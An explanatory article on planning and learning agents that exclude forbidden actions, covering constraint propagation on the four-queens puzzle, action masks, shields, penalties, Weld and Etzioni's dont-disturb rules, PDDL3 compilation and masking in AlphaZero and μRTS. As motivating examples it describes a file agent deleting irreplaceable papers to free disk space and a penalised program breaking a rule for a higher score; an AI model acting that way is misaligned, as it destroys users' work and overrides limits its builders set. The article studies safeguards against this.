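# Planning that rules out forbidden actions: constraints, action masks and shields

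## Ruling out a choice before trying it

Programs that plan or learn to act choose among actions, and usually some of those actions are ones their builders never want them to take. One response is to remove the forbidden actions first, so that the program chooses only among the rest. Chess programs do this with illegal moves, some drones with manoeuvres that could hit a wall, and some language-model assistants with commands that a company's rules exclude. The methods go by several names (constraints, action masks, shields) and draw on work in search, control engineering and the logic that computer scientists use to prove programs correct.

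### States, actions and plans

A state is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the task requires. It might describe where the pieces are on a board or which files are in which folder. An action takes the world from one state to the next. A system's action space is the set of all actions it can choose from, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one that meets the goal. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, planning is a search for a path through a graph whose nodes are states and whose arcs are actions.

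Drawing the graph outward from the starting state, with a new branch for every choice, produces a search tree. The number of branches at each node is the branching factor. With a branching factor of b, there are b^k sequences of k actions, so four choices at each of ten steps make 1,048,576 sequences. Removing a choice also removes every sequence that continues from it, so ruling out one of the four choices at every step leaves 59,049 sequences, under 6 percent of the original number.

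Often nobody can write down in advance what each action will lead to. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error instead. At each step it observes the state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, as Barto defines it in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives every possible action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent has to try an action to learn what it does. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) give this exploration as one reason why the method has no safety guarantee, because an agent that does not yet know the consequences of its actions will pick some harmful ones.

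### Four queens

Constraint satisfaction is a clear, simple example of removing options. It treats a problem as a set of variables, each with a domain (the list of values it may take), and a set of constraints, which are rules about which values may occur together. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain without breaking any constraint.

In the four-queens puzzle, the player must place four queens on a 4×4 board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Each column therefore holds one queen, so Mackworth (1977), in *Consistency in Networks of Relations*, gave each column one variable, whose value is the row of its queen. Each variable's domain is {1, 2, 3, 4}, which makes 4⁴ = 256 placements. If xᵢ is the row of the queen in column i, any two columns i and j must satisfy xᵢ ≠ xⱼ (different rows) and |xᵢ − xⱼ| ≠ |i − j| (different diagonals).

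The simplest method generates all 256 placements and tests each one. Backtracking is more efficient because it fills one column at a time and goes back as soon as two queens attack each other. If the first queen is in row 1 of column 1, backtracking tries sixteen more squares before showing that no solution has a queen in that corner.

Propagation reaches the same verdict without placing a second queen. It enforces a condition called arc consistency, under which a value stays on a column's list only if every other column still has at least one value compatible with it. A deletion in one column may rob a value elsewhere of its last partner, so the algorithm goes back and checks again until nothing changes. With the first queen in the corner, the deletions can run like this:

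| Step | Deleted square | Reason | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 | column 2, row 1 | same row as the first queen | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | column 2, row 2 | same diagonal as the first queen | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | column 3, row 1 | same row as the first queen | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
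| 4 | column 3, row 3 | same diagonal as the first queen | 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | column 4, row 1 | same row as the first queen | 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | column 4, row 4 | same diagonal as the first queen | 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 7 | column 2, row 3 | attacks both squares left in column 3 | 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 8 | column 3, row 4 | same row as the only square left in column 2 | 4 | 2 | 2, 3 |
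| 9 | column 4, row 2 | same row as the only square left in column 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | column 4, row 3 | same diagonal as the only square left in column 3 | 4 | 2 | none |

With the first queen in row 1 of column 1, no square is left for a queen in column 4, so no solution has a queen in that corner. This rules out 64 of the 256 placements, and by the mirror symmetry of the board it also rules out the 64 that begin in row 4. If the first queen goes in row 2 instead, the same procedure leaves one square in each of the other columns, which gives a solution with queens in rows 2, 4, 1 and 3.

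The checks can be done in any order. In *CS 486/686 CSP*, a set of exercises for a university course, Zhang and Gao work through the corner position in a different order, and column 3's list is the one that empties. The textbook's section on *Consistency Algorithms* confirms that the final lists are the same in any order, and that once one list is empty, every list connected to it will also empty if the algorithm keeps going.

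Step 7 deletes row 3 of column 2 even though no queen attacks it, because a queen there would leave column 3 with no legal square. Forward checking, a weaker method that Zhang and Gao also trace, makes only the deletions in steps 1 to 6. It has to place a second queen in row 3 of column 2 before column 3 runs out of legal squares. It then moves that queen to row 4 and places a third queen, which leaves column 4 with no legal square.

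Mackworth studied wasted effort, and showed in a five-variable example that plain backtracking rediscovered the same unusable value three times because it kept no record of the first discovery. Permanently deleting such a value takes little computation. When each constraint involves two variables, the work grows in proportion to the number of constraints times the cube of the number of values each variable can take. For eight queens that is 28 × 8³ = 14,336, up to a constant factor, whereas generate-and-test has 16,777,216 placements to check.

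### Removing, vetoing and penalising

Suppose the corner square carries a bonus of 2 points. A program that propagates first cannot choose the corner, because propagation has already removed it from the options. It starts in row 2 and finishes with a legal board but no bonus.

With a veto, the program may propose any square, and a separate check, or gate, tests each proposal before the queen is placed. If the program proposes the corner, the gate rejects it and either has the program propose another square or substitutes one itself.

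A penalised program can put its queens anywhere but loses 1 point for every pair that attack each other. Its best board has queens in rows 1, 4, 2 and 3, which keeps the one in the corner. The queens in columns 3 and 4 attack each other, so the board scores 2 − 1 = 1 point. A legal board scores 0, so the program breaks the rule to get a higher score.

Removal and veto rule out the same actions if they use the same check, but removal applies it before the agent chooses and a veto applies it afterwards. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call removal "action masking" and divide vetoes into replacement and projection. Replacement substitutes a safe action, either a random one or a standby manoeuvre, while projection substitutes the safe action nearest to the one the agent proposed. Researchers who build shields call removal "pre-shielding" and vetoes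 "post-shielding".

Penalties belong to a different family. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the penalised reward for taking action a in state s as

r_λ(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a),

where r is the ordinary reward, c is a cost that registers the violation, and the multiplier λ is, in their reading, the price of violating the rule. In the queens game λ was 1 and the corner was worth the price. Set λ above 2 and the best board becomes a legal one.

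A very large penalty can work as a prohibition on a 4×4 board, because the program can see every outcome before it moves, but an agent that learns by trial and error discovers the penalty for a violation by committing one. Designers of such problems also usually limit averages, requiring the agent to keep the expected total of c over a run at or below some threshold d. If each collision adds 1 to c, there is no discounting, and d is 0.01, a policy that collides once in every hundred runs meets the limit exactly. Könighofer and colleagues add that even a trained agent that always takes the action it rates best is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones. Krasowski and colleagues list other ways a penalty can fail, including a reward function that overlooks some detail and a deployed agent that meets states unlike those it trained on. Kushwaha and colleagues note that when a rule must hold at every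 step, such as the torque limit on a robot's motors, engineers often enforce it from outside the learner.

Penalties are still useful alongside a prohibition. When Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum and steady a quadrotor, every provably safe method kept the system safe, and training went better when the agent also lost some reward each time the safety check intervened.

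### Soundness and permissiveness

A filter on actions is sound if it blocks every forbidden action, and permissive if it allows every safe one. Either quality is easy to get alone, because a filter that blocks everything is sound and one that blocks nothing is permissive.

Krasowski and colleagues describe the actions verified as safe in a given state as a subset of the actions that are safe there, which are in turn a subset of all actions. The checker may therefore reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one. It rejects some safe actions because it calculates a region large enough to contain every state the action could lead to, and rejects the action if any part of that region is unsafe. For example, if a warehouse cart's checker assumes the weakest possible braking, the cart will refuse to enter some gaps where it would have stopped comfortably.

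Könighofer and colleagues describe shields as permissive because they leave safe actions alone, so an agent that attempts nothing unsafe behaves as though it had no shield. Under the strictest kind of shield, however, an action is safe only if the agent can avoid unsafe situations afterwards whatever its surroundings do. This standard gives very unlikely events the same weight as likely ones, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be overly conservative.

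Arc consistency errs in the opposite direction. It deletes only values that appear in no solution, but it can miss some of them. The textbook's example has three variables A, B and C, each with the values 1 to 4, and the constraints A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. Under each constraint on its own, every value of one variable has a compatible value of the other, so the algorithm deletes nothing, even though the problem has no solution.

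A puzzle solver can tolerate that because it can pick a queen up again, but a vehicle cannot undo a turn. A machine acting in the world has to do the look-ahead in step 7 before it moves, and that look-ahead has to be sound. Krasowski and colleagues therefore count an action as verified only if every state it could lead to is safe and itself offers at least one verified action. A system that starts in a state with a verified action will then always have another one until the task ends. Like the test on the board, this one checks whether a choice leaves a compatible next choice, but at the next moment instead of in the next column.

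When no safe action exists, a puzzle solver backtracks. For a shield, Könighofer and colleagues say the practical course is to lower the safety requirement if possible.

### Which rules, and which actions

Removing actions suits safety properties, which are rules requiring that some bad thing never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run of a program as an endless sequence of states and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later can repair it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch of behaviour can break it, since the good thing may still come. In symbols, P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite opening piece σᵢ such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every continuation β. It is a liveness property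 if every finite piece α has some continuation β for which αβ lies in P.

"The drone never hits a building" is a safety property. "The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is also a safety property, because a drone that hasn't arrived by minute 30 has already broken the rule. "The drone eventually arrives" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the door stays locked until the guard comes" combines a safety property (the door never opens before the guard comes) with a liveness property (the guard eventually comes).

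Blocking actions can stop a bad outcome just before it happens, but it can't make an agent reach its goal. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging station breaks no rule against collisions. Könighofer and colleagues describe a partial remedy. The shield can also block any action that would make the goal permanently unreachable, such as one that would leave a drone with too little battery to reach its destination. The agent must still find its way to the goal through its own exploration.

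An "illegal" action can be either invalid or forbidden. An invalid action is one that the environment would not carry out, like placing a queen in row 5 of a four-row board or making a bishop's move that the chess server rejects. A forbidden action is possible, but a rule excludes it. For example, a queen can stand on an attacked square, and a file manager can delete the only copy of a thesis. Filtering out invalid actions mostly saves effort, and missing one does little harm because the environment refuses it anyway. If a filter misses a forbidden deletion, the file manager deletes the file. The rules of chess also define exactly which moves are invalid, whereas somebody has to decide and write down which files matter.

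### Three questions for any such system

The value of banning actions depends on the answers to three questions, which apply equally to a file manager and an assistant that writes its plans in English.

How a program can rule out actions depends on what the actions are. On the queens board, it could test every value against every possible partner because the lists were short and complete. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so the program has to reason about intervals. If an action can be any text that a model writes, there is no list from which to remove the forbidden actions.

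A planner may rule out actions using the arithmetic of the puzzle, a rule that a person wrote, a model that predicts consequences (perhaps one learned from data), or another program's judgement of what a sentence means. The arithmetic is exact, but a learned model can be wrong about the case that matters.

Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee is always relative to its model of the world. The shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system has recognised the obstacle, so a drone that obeys its rule at every step can still fly into a glass door that its model records as open air.

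## A file-managing planner that must not destroy data

A user tells a software agent to bring a disk below 90 percent full, and the agent does so by deleting the irreplaceable LaTeX source files of someone's papers without first copying them to tape. Weld and Etzioni (1994) used this scenario in *The First Law of Robotics* to argue that an agent needs limits on how it reaches a goal as well as the goal itself. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and they worked out a small part of that rule for planning programs.

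They considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores every state of the world. The agent would then have to look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. Constraints can express less, but a planner using them can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking a rule.

### Preconditions and effects

A classical planner works from a written description of each action. The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action can happen, and the effects are the facts that it makes true or false. The Unix command `rm`, which deletes a file, might have this description:

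- Precondition: isa(f, file), meaning that f is a file on the disk.
- Effect: ¬isa(f, file), meaning that f is no longer a file on the disk.

A backup action would have the same precondition and the effect written.to.tape(f). Any fact that an action's description doesn't mention stays the same. Effects can also be conditional. For example, renaming a file destroys another file only when the new name is already in use.

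The planners Weld and Etzioni had in mind work backward from the goal. They add an action that achieves it, then treat that action's preconditions as subgoals and find actions to achieve those.

### Forbidding new damage

The rule that protects the papers is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)).

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the formula in brackets is true of a file that is on tape, on the disk, or both. To define what it means to obey such a rule, let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its instructions and Wⱼ the state after its j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ,

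if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

A substitution θ replaces variables such as f with particular names, and W ⊨ Cθ means that the resulting formula holds in W. So if paper.tex is on disk but not on tape at the start, it must be on at least one of them after every action. The agent may delete a file that is already on tape, because the formula stays true. It may also delete a scratch file it made itself, since that file was in neither place at the start.

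The rule therefore forbids only new violations. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a rule that nobody else may read a certain user's files. If one of those files is already readable when the agent starts, the agent does not have to fix it, but it must not make any others readable. A set of these dont-disturb rules is always consistent, because a plan that does nothing satisfies them all. Rules that required their conditions to hold at all times could contradict each other, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such rules is consistent.

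A rule of this kind is an effect constraint, which limits what an action changes in the world, whatever the action is called. The formula does not contain the command `rm`, and the rule also covers a clean-up script, a renaming that overwrites the file, and a command that erases the tape after the disk copy has gone. But its protection depends on the action descriptions. If the description of the renaming command omits the overwriting, the rule will not exclude it. The formula also concerns only whether a file exists, so the rule would allow a command that empties paper.tex but leaves a zero-length file.

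### The case of paper.tex

Suppose the planner considers adding `rm paper.tex` to its plan to free space. Before it adds any action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint, using a function called violation that returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. If the constraint is P ∨ Q and the effect is ¬P, the function returns ¬Q, because making P false breaks the constraint only when Q is also false. Here P is isa(paper.tex, file) and Q is written.to.tape(paper.tex), so the function returns "paper.tex is not written to tape".

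A result of "false" would mean that the effect can never break the rule. After any other result, the planner has to use one of four repairs:

| Repair | When it works | For `rm paper.tex` | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Fails, because paper.tex was a file at the start | Proportional to the size of the initial state |
| Confront | The effect is conditional, so the planner can make its condition false | Fails, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally | Proportional to the size of the condition |
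| Evade | The planner can make the returned condition false by the time the action is complete | Works if the planner copies the file to tape first | The time to work out what must hold beforehand |
| Refuse | Always available | Works, but the planner must find another way to free space | Constant |

Disavowing works for the scratch file because the file did not exist when the agent started. Confronting would suit the renaming command, because the planner can add the subgoal that no other file has the new name.

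To evade, the planner needs the file to be on tape after the deletion. It works backwards through the action to find what must be true beforehand, a calculation called regression. Deleting a file from the disk does not change the tape, so the file must already be on tape before `rm` runs. The planner makes this a subgoal and achieves it with the backup action. The finished plan copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes the disk copy. If there is no tape drive, the planner drops `rm paper.tex` and tries something else. If deleting unarchived papers is the only way to free the space, the agent must refuse the request.

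Each call to the violation function takes time O(ec), where e is the number of facts in the action's effects and c is the number of basic formulas in the constraint. For `rm` and the tape rule, that means comparing one effect with two formulas.

The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing an action removes a branch, which may speed up the search, but Weld and Etzioni warn that the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never halt. A planner can always try a longer plan, unlike the four-queens search, which is limited to four columns. Weld and Etzioni also note that when an action still has unfilled variables, the test may return a condition that is stricter than necessary, so it still blocks unsafe actions but may also refuse some safe ones.

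### Tidying up

Some conditions matter only at the end. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files, and the user only minds if they stay that way. For this, Weld and Etzioni define a weaker constraint, restore(C), which a plan satisfies with respect to a goal G if, for every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ).

Only the final state Wₙ counts, and the agent need not restore anything that the goal itself requires it to change.

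The two constraints and the goal have a strict order of priority. Safety comes first, so the agent refuses a request that it can carry out only by breaking a dont-disturb rule. The user's goal comes second and tidiness last, so the agent does the job even if the only way to do it leaves a file uncompressed.

The planner works in the same order, first finding a safe plan that reaches the goal without considering tidiness. It then checks the plan's actions with the same violation test and adds a clean-up goal for each mess, dropping any goal it cannot achieve. This method can fail when there are two safe ways to reach the goal and the planner chooses the one whose mess cannot be cleaned up. Letting it reconsider could mean searching every possible plan. Weld and Etzioni had not met this failure in the cases they tried, and they point out that most actions in a file system or a kitchen are easy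 to reverse.

### What the planner has to know

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has exactly its predicted effects. If any of these assumptions fails, a plan can satisfy the constraint in the planner's model and still lose the user's work. For example, the planner's record may show a backup that the tape does not contain, a colleague may add a chapter to paper.tex between the backup and the deletion, or the tape drive may report success after writing nothing.

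Weld and Etzioni leave open how to weaken these assumptions and whether constraints like theirs are the right way to represent harm at all. Some goals legitimately use up resources, and asking an agent to use as little as possible would again require searching for the best plan. Asimov's law also forbids harm through inaction. An agent could watch for other people's mistakes, but Weld and Etzioni expected that users would find this extremely annoying and that the agent might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing useful work.

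### Rules about whole sequences of states

Later planners generalized the idea into a language for rules about time. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, wrote rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One of their examples states that every object on the table at the start stays there in all later states, which has the same form as a dont-disturb rule. Shields for learning agents also often start from formulas in linear temporal logic.

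Their planner, TLPlan, searches forward from the initial state by simulating actions. It labels each simulated state with a formula that the rest of the plan must satisfy, and updates the formula at each step. For a rule "always φ", the planner tests φ in the current state. If φ holds, the planner passes "always φ" on to the next state. If φ is false, the whole formula becomes FALSE and the planner abandons the branch.

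Given the rule "always (paper.tex is on the disk or on tape)", TLPlan simulates the deletion, finds paper.tex in neither place and abandons that branch. Weld and Etzioni's planner rejects the deletion before adding it to the plan, whereas TLPlan has to generate the bad state first. Generating that state does no harm, because it exists only in the simulation.

Bacchus and Kabanza wrote their rules to speed up search, not to make plans safe. In the blocks world, a standard test in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, one rule was never to dismantle a tower that already matches the goal. With the full set of rules, their planner, TLPlan, solved problems with 100 blocks in about 8 minutes, while the other planners they tested seemed to reach their limit at 11 or 12. This is good evidence that removing branches can make planning much easier, but those rules removed only wasteful plans.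 Bacchus and Kabanza rely on the user to write rules that always preserve some solution. A safety rule also removes plans that would have worked, such as deleting the papers to free the disk in a single step.

The updating method never discards a branch that could still satisfy the rule, but it can keep one that no longer can. For example, an early action may use up a resource that a later requirement needs, and the planner does not detect the conflict.

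### Turning a rule into a precondition

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard way to describe planning problems, so that one planner can work on many of them. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, proposed an extension in which users can put conditions on the states that a plan passes through. Strong constraints are compulsory, while soft ones affect only the plan's quality. The main forms are:

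| Constraint | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds in every state | The paper is on the disk or on tape |
| at-most-once φ | φ holds during one unbroken stretch at most | The tape is in the drive during one stretch only |
| sometime-before φ ψ | If φ holds in some state, ψ held in an earlier one | The disk is blank only if the archive was complete earlier |
| sometime φ | φ holds in at least one state | The archive is complete at some point |
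| sometime-after φ ψ | Whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later | Whenever the vault is open, it is shut at some later point |

*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) treats the constraints in the first three rows ("always", "at-most-once" and "sometime-before") as safety properties, so the planner can rule out any action that would break one. The planner can only treat those in the last two rows ("sometime" and "sometime-after") as extra goals to reach before the plan ends.

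Their method, TCORE, rewrites the problem so that an ordinary planner that doesn't support constraints can solve it. For a rule "always φ", TCORE uses regression to find what must be true before each action for φ to be true afterwards. A fact will be true afterwards if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false. TCORE then adds the condition it finds to the action's preconditions.

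A PDDL description of deleting the paper could look like this:

```
(:action delete-paper
  :precondition (is-file paper)
  :effect (not (is-file paper)))
```

The rule is always (is-file paper ∨ on-tape paper). The action makes "is-file paper" false and does not affect "on-tape paper", so regression turns the formula into "false ∨ on-tape paper", which is just "on-tape paper". The compiled action is:

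```
(:action delete-paper
  :precondition (and (is-file paper)
                     (on-tape paper))
  :effect (not (is-file paper)))
```

The same rule adds the precondition "is-file paper" to an action that wipes the tape, and it leaves actions that affect neither fact unchanged. The planner now cannot delete the paper while the disk holds the only copy. It also needs no special repairs such as Weld and Etzioni's evasion, because it looks for an action that achieves "on-tape paper" just as it would for any other precondition.

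Bonassi and colleagues proved that the rewritten problem has a solution exactly when the original does. They tested the method on 416 problems from five planning domains, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. TCORE with a standard planner solved 311, and the best of the five rival systems solved 235. These figures measure how often a planner finds a plan in time, not how often plans are safe, because every plan for a correctly rewritten problem obeys the constraints.

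TCORE did badly in one domain, a purchasing problem called TPP, where it solved 22 of 98 problems and a rival method solved 58. Before TCORE adds any preconditions, it has to write out a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects. With 100 files and 50 folders, the action of moving a file from one folder to another needs 250,000 copies if every combination is included. In several TPP problems, TCORE never finished writing out the copies.

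### Later versions

*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) removes that stage. Its LiftedTCORE method applies regression to the general form of an action, so one description covers all files. On the paper's test problems, LiftedTCORE produced 7 actions on average, compared with about 21,000 for TCORE, and took less than a tenth of a second instead of 4 to 6 seconds.

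Their other method, LCC, doesn't use regression. For a rule "always φ", it adds φ itself as a precondition of every action. The planner can therefore take a step that breaks the rule, but it can't take any steps after that. A compulsory final action checks the last state, so every finished plan obeys the rule. Inside a planner, the delay only wastes some search. But if a program carried out each action as soon as its preconditions held, LCC would let it delete the paper and then leave it unable to do anything else.

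A standard planner solved 246 of the 280 problems with LCC, 245 with TCORE and 238 with LiftedTCORE. It solved only 158 with an older method that also avoids writing out the copies, partly because that method could not handle two of the seven domains. The smaller descriptions therefore made little difference to the number of problems solved, and TCORE was still the best of the three on a set of problems with hundreds of constraints each. Mantenoglou and colleagues attribute this to planners slowing down when every general action carries many extra conditions.

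Researchers have also applied compiled constraints to robot planners, which must choose continuous quantities such as grasps and positions as well as the order of the steps. In tests reported in *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), a compiler for such planners took roughly 30 to 80 milliseconds for each added constraint.

Other robotics researchers use PDDL3 rules to train or check language models that write plans. One example rule in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) is that no block may ever be on top of a fragile one. In *SLoSa* (2026), a small language model writes a complete plan, and a separate program tests the safety rules only once it has a complete sequence of executable steps. With the original description of `delete-paper`, such a model could write a plan that deletes the paper without a backup, and the safety check would reject the whole plan. With the compiled description, the same plan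 would fail at the deletion step because a precondition is not met.

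## Game-playing programs that cannot select illegal moves

Weld and Etzioni's planner checked each action's description against its rules before adding the action to a plan. A neural network that plays a game has no such descriptions and instead gives a number to every move on a fixed list, most of which are illegal in any one position.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 outputs, 73 for each of the 64 squares a piece might leave. The 73 consist of 56 straight-line moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight knight moves, and nine pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. Only 20 of the 4,672 moves are legal at the start of a game. AlphaZero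 applies an action mask, setting the probability of every illegal move to zero and scaling up the others so that they add up to 1.

### From scores to probabilities

A policy network gives each action a score, also called a logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If action i has score lᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(lᵢ) / (e^(l₀) + e^(l₁) + … ),

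where the sum runs over all the actions. A mask replaces the score of each excluded action with a very large negative number before this calculation.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that each have a score of 1. Each term in the softmax sum is e¹ ≈ 2.718, so each action has a probability of 0.25. If action a₂ is invalid, the mask changes its score to −100,000,000. A computer rounds e to that power to zero, so the other three actions each have a probability of one third.

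The mask also affects learning. In a policy gradient method, the program picks an action, sees how much reward follows, and adjusts the scores to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The gradient is the direction of that adjustment. If the program picks a₀ and the reward is 1, the gradient for a₀'s score is 1 − p₀, and for every other score it is minus that action's probability:

| Action | Probability without mask | Gradient without mask | Probability with mask | Gradient with mask |
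|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ (chosen) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| a₁ | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| a₂ (invalid) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The gradient for a₂ is zero because the mask replaces the network's score for a₂ with a constant, so changing the original score does not affect the result.

Huang and Ontañón proved that the usual learning rule still applies even though the mask sits outside the network. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the network's parameters, which roughly means that small changes in the parameters produce smooth changes in the probabilities. In any state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked gradient is therefore the correct gradient for the policy that the network and mask form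 together.

### Masks and penalties on larger maps

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. Games lasted at most 200 steps, and the agent earned 1 point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four runs.

An action in this game consists of eight choices, including which unit to command, what it should do and which unit to attack. The agent selects the unit and the target by choosing any square on the map for each, so the number of combinations grows from about 2.4 million on a 4×4 map to about 3.1 billion on a 24×24 map. Usually only two units can take orders, so an agent that picks a square at random finds one of them 12.5 percent of the time on the smallest map and about 0.35 percent on the largest.

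The mask covered only the choice of unit and target, so the agent could still give a unit a useless order. The penalised agents lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The table shows the average points per game, with the best of the four penalty settings for each map:

| Map | With mask | Share of training needed to solve the task with mask | Best penalty setting | Mask removed after training |
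|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 8.7% | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 11.1% | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 11.5% | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 18.4% | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the three larger maps, the penalised agents hardly learned the task. On the 24×24 map they took between 7,000 and 9,600 steps to earn their first point, while the masked agents took about 350. The size of the penalty was also hard to get right. Agents that lost a full point for each invalid action stopped taking invalid actions but harvested nothing, even on the smallest map, and Huang and Ontañón think the penalty discouraged them from exploring. On the 10×10 map, agents with no penalty spent about 193 of the 200 actions in a game on invalid units or units they didn't own.

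In theory, a large enough penalty has the same effect as a mask. *VAM* (2026), a study of masking in chess, describes a system that penalizes the agent for any move outside the mask and ends the attempt. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives those moves zero probability. But an agent still has to find that policy, and in μRTS the largest penalty gave some of the worst results. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy argue in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) that penalties are a poor way to learn which actions are invalid because they mix a fixed fact, whether an action is valid, with a noisy reward. One failed attempt should be enough to show that an action is invalid in that state.

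The masked update also has to be implemented correctly. Huang and Ontañón tested a version that used the mask to choose actions but not to calculate gradients. The third column of the first table shows this version, in which a₂'s score falls although the agent could not have chosen it. On the 24×24 map, it needed 49 percent of training to solve the task, and its policy changed much more sharply between updates. On the 4×4 map, though, it scored 59.6 points because it learned to cross the map for more resources.

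These experiments cover one harvesting task and one learning algorithm. The gap on the larger maps is too wide to attribute to luck in four runs, but a game with fewer invalid actions might show little difference, as the 4×4 map did.

### Losing an action before it is needed

Unmasked agents fail partly because valid actions are hard to find by chance. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann et al., 2026) describes another cause, using the example of a corridor that ends at a staircase. The action "descend" achieves nothing in the corridor, so whenever an unmasked agent tries it there, training lowers the action's score. The network uses the same parameters in every state, so the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. By the time the agent arrives, it almost never chooses "descend", the one action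 it needs.

They prove a bound on this effect for a network whose scores are linear, meaning that the score of action a in state s is φ(s)·wₐ, where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and wₐ is a list of weights for the action. The proof needs two conditions. Where the action is invalid, it must be worse than the best valid action, and the unvisited state s* must have features that overlap with those of the visited states. Each update then lowers the action's score at s* by

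κ = η φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)],

where η is the learning rate, E is the average over visited states, and c(s) is the action's probability multiplied by how much worse it is than the agent's average choice. Let K be the total of these reductions.

All n actions start with equal scores, and the updates to their scores at s* add up to zero. Because the exponential function is convex, the sum in the softmax denominator can't drop below its starting value. The term for action a is multiplied by e^(−K), so the probability of a at s* is at most e^(−K)/n. With 43 actions and K = 5, it falls from 0.023 to less than 0.00016.

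Many training methods add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. Zabounidis and colleagues show that the bonus keeps the probability above a guaranteed minimum, but this minimum can be extremely low. With a maximum reward of 1 per step and the settings Huang and Ontañón used (a bonus weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99), it is e^(−10,000). The real probability may stay far above that, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice.

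They tested the prediction in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Typically, five to eight are valid at any moment. "Descend" works only on a ladder, after the player has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of choosing "Descend" when it was valid dropped from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, that probability was between about 0.5 and 1. In a smaller game with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

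Unmasked agents recovered in Craftax once they had reached enough ladders. After a billion frames, the strongest type of network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agent scored slightly higher (19.2 against 18.9). So suppression mostly slowed training in these tests, but it would do more lasting harm if training were shorter or the rare action were harder to reach.

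### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask from agents that had trained with it. The agents still did useful work, but their scores fell from 40 to between 17 and 34. On the 16×16 map, about 165 of at most 200 actions in a game selected an invalid unit. The unmasked agents still did far better than the penalised agents on the three larger maps, but the best penalised agent did better on the smallest map.

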